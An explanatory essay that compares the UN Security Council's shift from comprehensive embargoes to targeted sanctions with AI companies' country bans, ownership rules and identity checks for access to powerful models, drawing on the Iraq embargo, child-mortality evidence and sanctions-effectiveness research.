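# Country bans or identity checks: can the UN's move to targeted sanctions guide access to powerful AI models?

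## Three ways to restrict access: by country, by name and by verified identity

Sanctions and export controls restrict dealings with particular countries, people or goods. The United Nations and national governments have used them for decades against states at war, armed groups and weapons programmes. Governments and AI companies now also restrict who may use the most capable AI models. They face a choice much like the one the UN Security Council made in the 1990s, when it turned from embargoes on whole countries, such as Iraq, to measures against named people and organisations. A company can refuse a model to everyone in a country, or it can admit users individually after checking who they are.

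In 2026 it became a practical question whether such identity checks (banks call them know-your-customer rules) could replace country bans on AI models, and how much evasion and harm to people who pose no threat would result. That year OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, extended identity checks to users who do cybersecurity work, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, introduced them for some accounts it had flagged. In June a US order against foreign users led Anthropic to switch off two models for every customer, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

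### Sanctions, export controls and terms of service

A sanction restricts dealings with a state, a group or a person to change the target's behaviour, deter others or signal a norm. Article 41 of the UN Charter allows the Security Council to impose sanctions short of armed force, up to the "complete or partial interruption of economic relations", as quoted in UN News' *UN sanctions*. A resolution needs nine of the Council's fifteen votes and no veto from any of the five permanent members. Every member state must then carry it out, as the sanctions scholar Thomas Biersteker explains in an interview with the United Nations.

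The widest sanction is a comprehensive embargo, a ban on nearly all trade and finance with a whole country. Targeted sanctions instead hit named people or organisations, or particular goods or activities. A fact sheet from the United Nations (2023) gives three as the most common:

- An asset freeze obliges banks, and anyone else who holds a listed party's money or property, to block it.
- A travel ban obliges states to turn a listed person away at the border.
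- An arms embargo forbids the sale of weapons to a country or group. Despite the name it is a targeted measure, because it covers one class of goods and leaves other trade alone.

Security Council Report's *UN Sanctions* also lists diplomatic measures and bans on single commodities, such as the one on Somali charcoal. The Council has no banks or border posts of its own, so each state has to write these measures into its own law. Mauritius did so with a 2019 statute, and Bank of Mauritius' *Implementation of Targeted Sanctions* sets out the duties of the country's financial institutions under it. States also impose sanctions on their own authority.

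Under export controls, a state first decides which goods, software and technology are sensitive, then requires a licence to send them abroad, or to certain destinations, users or uses. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs these controls for dual-use items, meaning civilian products with military applications. Under the US "deemed export" rule, a company that releases controlled technology to a foreign person inside the country is legally treated as having exported it to that person's country. Commerce can also tell a single firm by private letter that a particular transaction needs a licence. It has used these "is-informed" letters fairly regularly against sales of semiconductors and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026).

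A company can exclude users without any of this, through its terms of service, the contract that a customer accepts on signing up. OpenAI publishes a list of the countries and territories where it supports its API, the interface through which other software sends requests to its models. A customer who uses the service from anywhere else, or offers it to others there, may lose the account. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) added an ownership rule that bars companies, wherever they operate, if firms headquartered in unsupported regions own more than 50% of them.

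OpenAI's country restrictions differ greatly from the UN Security Council's sanctions. Of the countries that had a UN sanctions regime in April 2023, only North Korea is missing from OpenAI's list of supported countries, which includes Somalia, Yemen, Libya and Afghanistan. The list also leaves out China and Russia, which the Council cannot sanction against their will because each holds a veto. Country bans on AI models therefore come from governments and companies, without the backing of a UN committee.

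### How an API differs from a shipped good

A model behind an API runs on the provider's computers and sends users only its answers, so the provider keeps control that the seller of a shipped good loses. Egan and Heim (2023) drew the same contrast for AI chips in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. They argued that nobody can recall an exported chip or control its use, whereas a provider that rents out chips over the internet gives customers computing power only temporarily, and can measure their use and cut it off at any point.

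Open-weight models fall on the shipped side of that line. Their developers publish the trained parameters for anyone to download and run without permission, and no later sanction, country ban or identity check can take back copies already downloaded. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) therefore sorts models by capability. It proposes open weights for small teaching models, where the potential for misuse is low, and possible registration and identity verification for more capable ones, which developers could offer as gated downloads or hosted access. A gated download lets the provider check users before they get a copy but gives it no control afterward, whereas the provider can end hosted access at any time.

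A provider that offers its model through an API can also see every request as it arrives, though it may not keep the record for long. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of controls that apply while a model is running, reports that OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default and lets customers opt for no retention. The standard period on Google's Vertex AI cloud service is 90 days, or 60 days for certain powerful models, including Claude Mythos and Claude Fable.

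The provider knows much less about the person. At sign-up it may have an email address, a payment card and an internet address. The email address is evidence of almost nothing. The card points to the country of the bank that issued it, and the internet address to the place where the connection appears to start. OpenAI acts on both, but it can block people by mistake. People who have connected from an unsupported country may still get an error after they return home, according to its *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories*, which suggests clearing the browser's cache and cookies. Business accounts leave a further gap, because one API customer may build an app for thousands of people while the provider deals only with the customer.

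US law has not settled whether answering a request over an API counts as an export. Advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 said that remote access to cloud software was not an export as long as no technology or source code was transferred, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The June 2026 order was based on the opposite view, and Commerce ended it on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls* (2026). In November the government did extend its controls to remote access, but the rule covers advanced chips and servers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule as a way to stop restricted users from renting that hardware through data centres in third countries.

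### Know-your-customer rules

Know-your-customer (KYC) rules come from banking. In the United States they go back to the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, and after the attacks of 11 September 2001 the Patriot Act required banks to build fuller programmes for identifying customers, as Nover, in *Banking rules are coming to AI*, recounts. The international standard comes from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that works against money laundering and terrorist financing. Its Caribbean counterpart reproduces the text in CFATF's *Recommendation 10*. Banks may keep no anonymous accounts, and they owe four duties towards a customer:

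1. Identify the customer, and verify the identity with reliable, independent documents or data.
2. Identify the beneficial owner, which the Bank for International Settlements explains as the natural person who ultimately owns or controls the customer, or on whose behalf the customer is acting.
3. Understand the purpose of the business relationship.
4. Keep watching, and compare the customer's transactions with what the bank knows about the customer.

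A bank that cannot do these things must refuse the account or close it, and should consider reporting the customer to the authorities. Banks also screen customers against sanctions lists as part of the same routine, but the legal basis is different. A bank required to freeze a listed person's money can comply only by comparing its customers with the list, and the comparison is of little use until the bank has established who its customers and their owners are.

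The FATF standard treats a customer's country as one factor among several, whereas a country ban decides on country alone. This difference matters a great deal for AI. Under the standard, a connection with a country under sanctions or embargo is one possible sign of higher risk, as is a needlessly complex ownership structure or a business that runs on cash. When the risk is higher, the bank should gather more information about the customer, the source of the funds and the reasons for a transaction, get approval from senior management, and monitor the customer more closely. Higher risk alone doesn't require the bank to refuse the customer. When the risk is lower, the bank may carry out lighter checks.

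Egan and Heim proposed in 2023 that companies renting out computing power for AI carry out KYC checks, but only on customers whose computing use exceeds a threshold, so that ordinary customers would be exempt. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that US cloud companies collect identity information much as banks do. Identity checks for AI models copy only part of the banking routine. *Beyond Training* describes a control that gives API customers authenticated accounts and makes their requests traceable, and it distinguishes this from full regulatory KYC. A company can verify a customer's identity without learning who pays that customer or why.

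### Country ban, blocklist and allowlist

A country ban refuses people according to their country. A blocklist admits everyone except the parties that some authority has named, while an allowlist admits only those who have passed a check. Both lists can be called "targeted" because they deal with individuals, but only a blocklist admits someone nobody has checked.

UN targeted sanctions are a blocklist. In April 2023 the Security Council's consolidated list held just over 1,000 people and organisations, from 345 under the regime against Islamic State and Al-Qaida to 3 under the one for Sudan. Everyone else was free of those measures without having to prove anything. The authority has to find each dangerous party, name it and keep its entry current, and any it overlooks remain unrestricted.

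Most identity-gated access to AI uses an allowlist, so applicants must prove they qualify, and harmless people who can't produce the evidence are excluded. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) proposes such a system for giving cyber defenders early use of powerful models. A defender would apply and describe the intended use. The developer, or a third party acting for it, would run KYC checks on the organisation's legal status and security practices, and on particular staff, then grant or deny access. Approved users would have to prove their identity again at each login, for instance with a hardware key. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber follows a similar pattern. It began in February 2026 with automated identity verification and later added tiers for people willing to prove more about themselves, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*.

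The UN Security Council moved from banning whole countries to sanctioning the targets it named and leaving everyone else alone. A company that replaced a country ban with identity checks would be making a different change, because it would ask everyone in that country to prove their identity.

Real systems combine these designs. SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026) reports that Anthropic's policy, in force since 8 July 2026, provides for requesting a passport or driver's licence and a selfie only from a small subset of users whose accounts it has flagged but not banned. Most users never face this check, so the system works more like a blocklist with an identity check for flagged accounts. At OpenAI, an organisation that fails verification keeps its existing access but can't use the features that require verification. This is tiered access,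 in which stronger proof unlocks more capable or less restricted models.

### A hospital programmer under each design

Suppose a programmer works at a public hospital in a country that is not on OpenAI's list. She maintains the software that calculates drug doses and wants a model to check it for errors.

Under a country ban, her project is irrelevant. The provider refuses the connection because her internet address is in an unsupported country. If she tries again from a conference abroad, the provider may accept her address but reject her bank card. The ban costs little to run and requires no information about her, but without that information the provider cannot tell her apart from an engineer at the military laboratory across town.

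Under a blocklist, the provider checks her name and the hospital's against a list. Neither is on it, so she can start work within minutes. She may have trouble if she shares a name with a listed person, because the provider then needs a date of birth or passport number to tell them apart. She may also have trouble if the ministry that runs the hospital is listed and the provider applies an ownership rule. But the engineer at the laboratory gets in just as quickly as she does unless the engineer or the laboratory is listed. A listed person can also get in by typing a false name if the provider doesn't verify names. An effective blocklist therefore needs some of the identity checks of an allowlist.

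Under an allowlist she has to make her case, and the outcome depends on which documents the provider accepts. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* requires a physical government ID from a supported country, so the identity check still excludes her by country, and her national passport fails before anyone considers the hospital or the dosing software. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* accepts photo IDs from "most countries", but the company's regional restrictions still apply to her whatever her passport proves. Moving abroad might not help either. In October 2026 Russian passport holders, one of them a paying subscriber in New Zealand, said that Anthropic had suspended their accounts after identity checks, according to Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026). Anthropic has not confirmed that nationality was the reason.

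An allowlist would help her only if the provider accepted her passport as evidence of her identity without also treating it as grounds for refusal. She would then need documents about the hospital that a foreign company could verify, and a use that the company's reviewers found convincing. The engineer across town could also apply, and the reviewers would have to distinguish between the two applicants.

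## Why the UN turned from embargoes to named targets, and what that achieved

The UN's embargo on Iraq, which began in 1990, covered all trade with the country except for a narrow allowance for medicine and food, and made almost no distinction between a hospital and a military laboratory. The hardship of the following decade turned many governments against comprehensive trade embargoes. The Security Council last imposed one in 1994, according to *Thinking about United Nations targeted sanctions* (2016), a chapter in a book on the targeted sanctions that replaced them.

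Many people wrongly believe that the embargo killed half a million Iraqi children, and they overestimate how well the UN's later sanctions punished only the guilty.

### The embargo on Iraq

Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990. Four days later the Security Council adopted Resolution 661 by thirteen votes to none, with Cuba and Yemen abstaining. It required every state to stop importing from Iraq and occupied Kuwait, and to stop selling goods or transferring money to them, with exceptions for medical supplies and, in humanitarian circumstances, food. A committee of all fifteen Council members, known as the 661 Committee, oversaw the embargo. A US-led coalition drove the Iraqi army out of Kuwait early in 1991, but the Council said it would keep the embargo until Iraq gave up its weapons of mass destruction. Most of the embargo lasted until Saddam Hussein fell in 2003.

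The UN Charter did not require the Security Council to impose comprehensive sanctions. Article 41 leaves the form of sanctions open, whereas the Covenant of the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, had prescribed comprehensive diplomatic and economic sanctions (Security Council Report, 2013).

Iraq was vulnerable to an embargo because it depended on oil exports and imported about 70% of its food (Dyson and Cetorelli, *Changing views on child mortality and economic sanctions in Iraq*, 2017). The six-week war of 1991 then damaged its power, water and sewage systems. A UN panel later estimated that GDP fell by two-thirds that year, after oil production dropped by 85% and the war devastated industry (MEES, *Gulf War Induced 66% Fall In Iraqi GDP*, 1999). Incomes had already been falling since the war with Iran in the 1980s (*Causes and differentials of childhood mortality in Iraq*). The panel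 concluded that Iraqis would not be suffering such deprivation without both the Council's prolonged measures and the effects of the war (quoted in Human Rights Watch, 2000).

The exemption for medicine could not protect people's health by itself. Richard Garfield, a professor of nursing at Columbia University, explained why in *The Public Health Impact of Sanctions* (2000), published by the Middle East Research and Information Project. Hospitals need electricity for X-ray machines and vaccine refrigerators. Clean water needs pumps, spare parts and engineers, and without oil revenue the Iraqi government could not pay for the upkeep. Generating capacity fell from 9,295 megawatts in 1990 to 2,300 after the war, and had recovered only to 4,400 by 1998. Iraq recorded 18 broken water mains in 1985–90 and 1,800 in the next six years. Between 1990 and 1996, water pumped per person fell from 330 litres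 to 218 in Baghdad and halved in the rural centre and south. The average food supply shrank by about a third.

The government rationed food from the start, which may have prevented mass starvation but also made families dependent on the state. Sarah Graham-Brown, writing for MERIP in the same year, described a smuggling economy run largely by networks close to the political leadership and the security services. The embargo made Iraq poorer, but Saddam Hussein's government had a large say in which Iraqis bore the hardship, and it looked after its own supporters.

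### Oil-for-Food

In April 1995 the Council offered partial relief in Resolution 986, the basis of the Oil-for-Food programme. Iraq could sell a limited amount of oil. Buyers paid into a UN-controlled account, and the UN released the money for food, medicine and other civilian goods, war reparations and its own costs. Negotiations with Baghdad were slow, and the first medical supplies did not arrive until May 1997.

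Over the programme's first six phases, each about six months long, Iraq exported 1,488 million barrels of oil worth $20.7 billion, according to a report by the UN Secretary-General on ReliefWeb. Human Rights Watch noted that food deliveries added to the monthly ration and lowered market prices. Garfield reported that clinics in the centre and south lacked essential medicines on 24 days in August 1998 and on eight days that December. But the Secretary-General stressed that the programme was never intended to meet every humanitarian need. Food and medicine were much easier to supply than a working electricity grid, and the UN panel found the money far too little to repair the country's infrastructure, according to Inter Press Service.

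The 661 Committee was a further obstacle because its members could hold up an order if they thought the goods had a military use. The US representative did so most often. Graham-Brown wrote that until 2000 the committee had no clear definition of humanitarian goods, and its definition of "dual-use" items kept shifting. The difficulty was partly real, since chlorine purifies drinking water and is also a chemical weapon. An AI model that finds flaws in software can likewise help both a hospital's technicians and people attacking its systems.

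In May 2002 the Council drew up a list of goods with possible military uses and let nearly everything else through without the committee's approval. In the terms used earlier for people, it replaced an allowlist for goods with a blocklist, though the embargo formally remained in place.

### The disputed deaths of children

The best-known charge against the embargo comes from a 1999 survey of child mortality across Iraq by UNICEF, the UN children's agency. UNICEF worked with the Iraqi government in the centre and south, where it sampled nearly 24,000 households, and with the local authorities in the Kurdish north (UNICEF, 1999). In the centre and south, deaths before the age of five rose from 56 per 1,000 live births in 1984–89 to 131 per 1,000 in 1994–99.

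UNICEF's director, Carol Bellamy, said that half a million fewer children would have died in 1991–98 if mortality had kept falling as it did in the 1980s, according to a copy of the announcement held by CASI, a British campaign against the sanctions. She did not say that sanctions had caused all of the difference between the survey results and that hypothetical trend. But the figure became known as the number of children killed by sanctions. It alarmed human rights groups and some UN member states, and Saddam Hussein used it to campaign for lifting the embargo, according to the *Introduction* (2016) to the same study of targeted sanctions.

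Researchers had good reason to trust the survey, because the sample was large, the interviewers were trained women doctors and medical graduates, and an independent panel found no problems with the data. *Sanctions and childhood mortality in Iraq*, Ali and Shah's analysis in *The Lancet*, drew on interviews with 23,105 women in the centre and south. But the government had supplied the field staff there, as it had for a small survey in Baghdad in 1995 from which researchers estimated 567,000 child deaths. One of the researchers on the Baghdad survey later arranged for new teams, each with a foreign supervisor and a Jordanian interviewer, to revisit mothers who had reported deaths. The teams could not confirm many of those deaths, and some turned out to have been miscarriages or stillbirths.

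The decisive evidence came after 2003, when three more surveys collected women's full birth histories, which let demographers estimate child mortality in the 1990s. They covered 21,000 households in 2004, 18,000 in 2006 and about 36,000 in 2011. In all three, under-five mortality in 1995–2000 was around 40 per 1,000, with only a slight rise between 1990 and 1991. Dyson and Cetorelli conclude that Saddam Hussein's government rigged the 1999 results, either during the interviews or when staff entered the data. In 2009 the UN raised its estimate of Iraqi life expectancy for 2000–2005 from 57 years to 70.

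Child mortality in Iraq almost certainly did not double, though some people still reject this conclusion. Demographers who used the 1999 data put the excess deaths of 1991–98 at between 380,000 and 480,000, while a working group of the UN's inquiry into Oil-for-Food estimated no more than 68,000 for 1991–96. *Diarrhoea and acute respiratory infections prevalence and risk factors among under-five children* compares the two estimates. GICJ, an advocacy group, disputes Dyson and Cetorelli's paper in *The boundless attempts to conceal and justify the brutal Sanctions Regime*. It is reasonable to worry that women may forget to mention a child who died many years earlier. The organisers of the 2004 survey suspected so much under-reporting that they interviewed every household again, and the rates were still low. Three surveys that agree with one another, two of them run by UNICEF with Iraq's post-war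 health ministry, are much stronger evidence than one whose field staff worked for a government with a strong motive to inflate the figures.

Iraq's under-five mortality did not improve much either. Progress had been slow since the early 1980s, and by 2010–15 the rate was about twice that of neighbouring countries. Dyson and Cetorelli blame Saddam Hussein's rule as a whole and call the sanctions "a very small part" of the disasters he brought on the country. Their data on child deaths cannot support so broad a claim, because a population can become much poorer and sicker without more of its small children dying. They accept that sanctions greatly reduced imports of food and medicine, and suggest that rationing and the government's growing skill at evasion softened the effects.

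Garfield's "conservative" estimate of 300,000 excess child deaths is unreliable because it depends on the discredited 1999 survey. His evidence on electricity, water pipes and clinics does not depend on that survey, though the exact figures are less certain. He put access to clean water at 79% of the population in 1995, whereas the UN panel reported in 1999 that 41% had regular access. There is still good evidence of impoverishment, failing public services and poor nutrition. The embargo was one major cause, along with war and misrule.

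### From Haiti and Yugoslavia to named targets

After its embargo on Iraq, the Council imposed comprehensive embargoes on two more countries. It did so on Yugoslavia, by then only Serbia and Montenegro, in 1992 during the Bosnian war, and on Haiti in 1994, after soldiers had overthrown the elected president. According to *Refinement and Reform in UN Sanctions* (Cortright, Lopez and Gerber, 2001), the Yugoslav embargo helped push Belgrade towards the Dayton peace agreement. Graham-Brown cites observers who found that it also impoverished and criminalised Serbian society and strengthened authoritarian rule. In Haiti, the threat of a US invasion removed the junta within months, before the full embargo had changed the junta's policy.

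Haiti was also the first case in which the Council froze the assets of designated individuals. Its sanctions on Iraq, Libya and Yugoslavia had frozen only government assets. Banks found it much harder to identify a colonel's savings and the companies he really owned than a central bank's accounts.

The Council expanded its sanctions against UNITA, the rebel movement in Angola's civil war, in stages. It banned sales of arms and oil to UNITA in 1993, restricted its leaders' travel and its offices abroad in 1997, and banned its diamonds and froze its assets in 1998. For years these measures achieved little. Then in 1999 Robert Fowler, the Canadian ambassador who chaired the sanctions committee, began pressing governments and companies to comply. In a March 2000 report, a panel of experts implicated two sitting heads of state in violations. Cortright and colleagues judge that the stronger sanctions,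 together with military pressure, weakened UNITA.

The UN's sanctions appear to have had little effect on the Taliban, who then ruled Afghanistan. In 1999 the Security Council froze their assets and grounded their aircraft to make them hand over Osama bin Laden, and in 2000 it added an arms embargo. It approved five monitors in New York and fifteen in the countries around Afghanistan to watch the embargo, but the attacks of 11 September 2001 delayed their deployment. The sanctions list, which began with the Taliban and Al-Qaida, soon created a legal problem because the people on it had no court to appeal to. This led to the Kadi case in Europe.

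Meanwhile three European governments had brought diplomats, bankers, lawyers and academics together to work out how such measures should operate:

- Switzerland's Interlaken process (1998–99) dealt with financial sanctions. It produced model wording for Council resolutions and a model law that states could adapt. Both had to define what counts as "funds", what it means to freeze them, and when a listed person owns or controls an asset indirectly.
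- Germany's Bonn–Berlin process (1999–2000) did similar work for arms embargoes and for travel and aviation bans, with draft resolutions that spelled out which goods, services and flights a ban covers.
- Sweden's Stockholm process (2001–03) took up implementation. Its guidelines covered the UN's monitoring of sanctions, the laws and agencies that states need to carry them out, and ways of keeping lists accurate and countering evasion.

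The Council moved to targeted sanctions several years before anyone wrote the manuals for them. A list of names is of little use against a target that can trade through a subsidiary. Anthropic's 50% rule addresses this same problem of indirect ownership.

### How often targeted sanctions worked

The largest attempt to measure the results came from the Targeted Sanctions Consortium, a group of more than fifty scholars and practitioners led from the Graduate Institute in Geneva. The Institute's *Targeted Sanctions* reports that the group's final database covers all UN targeted sanctions from 1991 to 2014, in 23 country regimes. Because a sanctions regime can change its aims and methods completely over twenty years, as the one on Somalia did, the researchers divided the 23 regimes into 63 episodes. A new episode usually began when a Council resolution changed the measures, their targets or their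 purpose.

*The effectiveness of United Nations targeted sanctions* (Biersteker, Tourinho and Eckert, 2016) distinguishes three purposes that public debate tends to merge. Sanctions can coerce a target into changing its behaviour. They can constrain it by cutting off what it needs, such as money or weapons, or raising the price. They can also stigmatise it by signalling that it has broken an international norm. This approach contrasts with the common assumption that sanctions work by causing economic pain and that more pain brings more political gain. A group like Al-Qaida is very unlikely to give up its cause because of an asset freeze, but the freeze may leave it with less money for attacks.

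Under the Targeted Sanctions Consortium's codebook (2019), coders rated the outcome for each purpose from 1 to 5 and the contribution of UN sanctions to that outcome from 0 to 5. An episode counted as effective if the outcome scored 4 or 5 and the contribution scored at least 3, which means that the sanctions reinforced other measures. It counted as mixed if the outcome scored 3 and the contribution at least 3, and as ineffective if either score was below 3.

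Libya is a good example of success. After the 1988 bombing of a Pan Am airliner over Lockerbie, the Council demanded that Libya surrender two suspects. Libya handed them over for trial in April 1999, and later paid compensation and renounced terrorism. The coders rated coercion 4 instead of 5 because the terms differed from those in the original resolutions.

The consortium published early results in Targeted Sanctions Consortium's *Designing United Nations Targeted Sanctions* (2012). Biersteker and van Bergeijk, in *How and when do sanctions work?*, later reported lower rates:

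| Purpose | Effective, early analysis of 56 episodes | Effective, later analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Coerce | 13% | 10% |
| Constrain | 42% | 27% |
| Signal | 43% | 27% |

By the later count, targeted sanctions succeeded less than one time in four on average. The Peterson Institute's older database shows success in about one case in three, but it uses a different definition of success, and most of its almost 200 cases are not UN sanctions.

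The drop between the two columns shows how much the results depend on the coders. The final database has seven more episodes than the early one, but even if all seven had failed, the rates for constraining and signalling would have fallen only to about 37% or 38%. The researchers must therefore have changed earlier scores or redrawn the boundaries of some episodes. They had called the first results preliminary, and they described any such database as thousands of "semi-subjective judgments".

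The three rates are also less comparable than they look. Coercion succeeds only if the target does most of what the Council demanded, while a signalling score depends partly on how clearly the Council stated the norm, which the Council controls. An episode can score 4 for constraint if the target merely faced higher costs and made minor changes of strategy, or showed signs of financial or logistical trouble. Targets in the effective episodes still hid their identities, used safe havens and traded through third countries.

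The Council also never used sanctions alone. In the 56 episodes of the early analysis, diplomatic negotiations accompanied sanctions more than 90% of the time, peacekeepers were deployed in 59% and military force was used in 55%. When a rebel army loses both its diamond income and a series of battles, the researcher classifying the case has to guess how much the lost income mattered.

The bigger problem is that the database has no comparison group. The consortium left out both comprehensive embargoes and similar crises in which the Council imposed no sanctions. Its figures can show that targeted sanctions constrain more often than they coerce, but not whether they work better or worse than an embargo would have.

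Cortright and colleagues attempted that comparison for the fourteen UN cases between 1990 and 2001, and comprehensive embargoes did better. They counted a case as at least partly successful if sanctions helped to bring partial compliance, supported a lasting settlement or weakened an abusive regime's military power. By that standard, comprehensive measures succeeded in three cases out of four and targeted ones in two out of ten. But they counted Angola as comprehensive, on the grounds that the layers of sanctions against UNITA added up to a near-embargo on its territory. If Angola counts as targeted, comprehensive measures succeeded in two cases out of three and targeted ones in three out of eleven. Five of the targeted failures were stand-alone arms embargoes, which the Council had imposed late and barely enforced. Without those five of the eleven, targeted sanctions succeeded in three cases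 out of six.

The comparison settles little because there are so few cases and the Council did not choose its instrument at random. Iraq and Yugoslavia faced embargoes because the Council took those wars very seriously, and both also faced military force. The Council turned away from embargoes mainly because they harmed civilians, and there is no evidence in this record that it did so because named targets had proved more effective.

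The figures on constraint are the most relevant to AI access, because a company that refuses a model to a weapons laboratory wants to deny it a capability and rarely expects the laboratory's government to change policy as a result. The 10% success rate for coercion is therefore the wrong benchmark. The 27% rate for constraint is also a poor forecast for AI models, because the Council relies on 193 states to block money and weapons, whereas an API provider enforces its own refusals.

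### Lists rarely stand alone

Most UN targeted sanctions regimes combine a list of names with bans on whole categories of trade. In the fourteen cases that Cortright and colleagues reviewed, financial sanctions always came with other measures. The consortium ranked the types of sanctions by how narrowly they can be targeted. Asset freezes and travel bans on individuals are the narrowest. Diplomatic sanctions, arms embargoes, bans on commodities such as diamonds or timber, and transport bans affect progressively more people, and restrictions on oil or the financial sector affect much of the population. The effects of an oil embargo are therefore closer to those of a comprehensive embargo than to those of a travel ban.

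The Council's broader sanctions tended to work better than its narrowest ones. In the early analysis, sanctions constrained their targets more often when they included aviation bans, financial restrictions or bans on oil, diamonds and timber, and when they applied to an entire country. Sanctions limited to one region did worse, partly because companies struggled to work out which of their transactions were covered. These are correlations, as the consortium emphasised, and the Council may have applied broader measures where it had more political support. But they count against the assumption that a better list of names is enough.

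The sanctions on North Korea show how broad a targeted regime can become. In 2006, after the country's first nuclear test, the Council banned trade in heavy weapons, sensitive technology and luxury goods, and provided for asset freezes. In 2016 and 2017, after further nuclear and missile tests, it limited North Korea's coal exports and then banned them, along with exports of iron, lead, seafood, textiles, machinery and farm products. It also capped deliveries of refined oil at 500,000 barrels a year, banned the sale of industrial machinery and vehicles to the country, and told states to send North Korean workers home within two years. According to the US mission to the UN, the bans in place by September 2017 covered more than 90% of the country's publicly reported exports for 2016. The regime still counts as targeted because each measure names a product or an activity, but textile workers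 and fishermen would find it hard to distinguish from an embargo. The consortium's effectiveness scores stop at the start of 2014, so they don't cover this expansion.

The measures on Iran are narrower. The Council lifted them as part of the 2015 nuclear agreement but kept a "snapback" procedure for restoring them. Britain, France and Germany triggered it in August 2025, and the old resolutions came back into force that September. They forbid Iran to enrich uranium or work on ballistic missiles that could carry nuclear weapons, and ban trade with it in related technology and most major weapons. They also freeze the assets of listed people and organisations, restrict the travel of listed individuals, call on states to inspect suspicious cargo, and limit financial services that could help the nuclear or missile programmes. They do not ban Iranian oil or ordinary trade. The wider restrictions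 on Iran's oil and banks come from the United States and the European Union, acting on their own authority. Russia and China regard the restoration as legally void, so states do not apply even these UN measures uniformly.

### Whether targeted sanctions are more humane

Cortright and colleagues reported in 2001 that no targeted UN sanctions had caused "serious adverse humanitarian consequences". In 2012 the Targeted Sanctions Consortium found negative humanitarian effects in 39% of the sanctions episodes it studied, increased corruption and crime in 62%, stronger authoritarian rule in 53% and diversion of resources in 41%.

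The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because they use different thresholds for harm. Cortright and colleagues were looking for serious harm, with Iraq as the obvious standard. The consortium's coders answered yes or no, and they could answer yes if sanctions had directly disrupted basic services or needs, for instance by blocking a delivery of medical equipment. A "yes" could therefore mean anything from a late shipment to hunger across a province. The 39% indicates how often harm occurred but not how severe it was, so it is compatible with the view that targeted sanctions usually hurt civilians much less than the Iraq embargo did.

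Sierra Leone is the hardest case for the more optimistic finding. After a coup in 1997, the Council banned sales of oil and arms to the country and restricted travel by the junta's members. On paper these measures were targeted, but the West African regional bloc ECOWAS had already imposed a broader embargo, and the Council authorised it to enforce the UN measures too. Aid agencies had great difficulty getting food and medicine into the country, and the lack of fuel made it hard to move what did arrive. War and the collapse of the government were also doing damage, so the hunger can't be attributed to the sanctions alone. But civilians faced much more than the UN's restrictions, because the troops and border officials who enforced them were also enforcing the broader embargo.

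An article for the Carnegie Council, an ethics institute in New York, argues that every type of targeted sanction has problems with implementation, humanitarian impact or, in some cases, the rights of listed people. Better drafting may fix some of these problems, but others come from conflicting interests. An arms embargo can leave a population without protection from a better-armed neighbour. A bank that wants to avoid dealing with a listed person may also refuse lawful customers.

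Some evidence also suggests that more effective sanctions do more humanitarian harm. In the consortium's early analysis, humanitarian consequences accompanied sanctions that effectively constrained their targets. Failed attempts to coerce were less likely to have such consequences, which the researchers suggested was perhaps because those sanctions did so little. Targeted sanctions may therefore owe part of their better humanitarian record to weak enforcement, since an arms embargo that nobody enforces neither harms civilians nor stops weapons.

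## How AI models are blocked by country and by ownership

An AI company can enforce its own country ban, but it has to infer each user's location from indirect evidence. Since September 2025 Anthropic has also barred companies because of who owns them, and a user's internet connection gives no evidence of ownership.

### How a provider places a user

A country ban starts with a list of the places where the company offers its service, and the company refuses access everywhere else by default. OpenAI publishes no separate list of unsupported countries. Sputnik, the Russian state news agency, reports in *美国公司禁止俄中等国公司使用Claude* (2026) that Anthropic's policy in November 2026 also treats any unlisted country or region as unsupported. This is an allowlist of countries, in the sense used earlier for people. Anthropic's terms of service require compliance with its list, so the company can close an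 account for breach of contract without relying on any law.

When someone connects, the provider looks up the internet address in a database that matches addresses to countries. But the address belongs to the machine making the connection, which may be far from the user. In 2025 Google warned users of Colab, its service for running code on Google's computers, that regional restrictions depended on the Colab machine's location, not theirs. A virtual private network (VPN) creates the same mismatch on purpose by routing the connection through another country. People in China could still reach Claude and ChatGPT that way in 2025, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority-controlled by China, Russia, Iran, and North Korea*. But in October 2026, users in Russia and Hong Kong lost access to Claude despite using VPNs. The journalist Черкесова suggested in *Anthropic усилила блокировки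 Claude* that Anthropic might be enforcing its regional restrictions more strictly.

Even an accurate internet address shows only where someone is at that moment. OpenAI warns customers from supported countries that they may have trouble logging in while travelling in an unsupported one. Someone from Moscow can log in while on holiday in Istanbul, because Turkey is supported and Russia is not.

A provider can ask for a phone number at sign-up. Claude's website requires one from a supported location, and the user must also be in such a location, according to Anthropic's *I don't have a phone number from a supported location*. The number shows which country's phone network issued it. An engineer who moves from Shanghai to Berlin and keeps her Chinese number fails this check until she buys a German SIM card, while someone in Minsk with a Polish SIM card passes it.

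Paying customers also provide a card and a billing address. OpenAI blocks customers who use payment methods from countries outside its list. A billing address is weak evidence by itself because the customer types it in, so Anthropic told customers in 2025 to make sure their address matched the country of their payment method. This makes a false address harder to use, but a match shows only that someone has a bank account in that country, not who is using the model. People on a free plan need no card.

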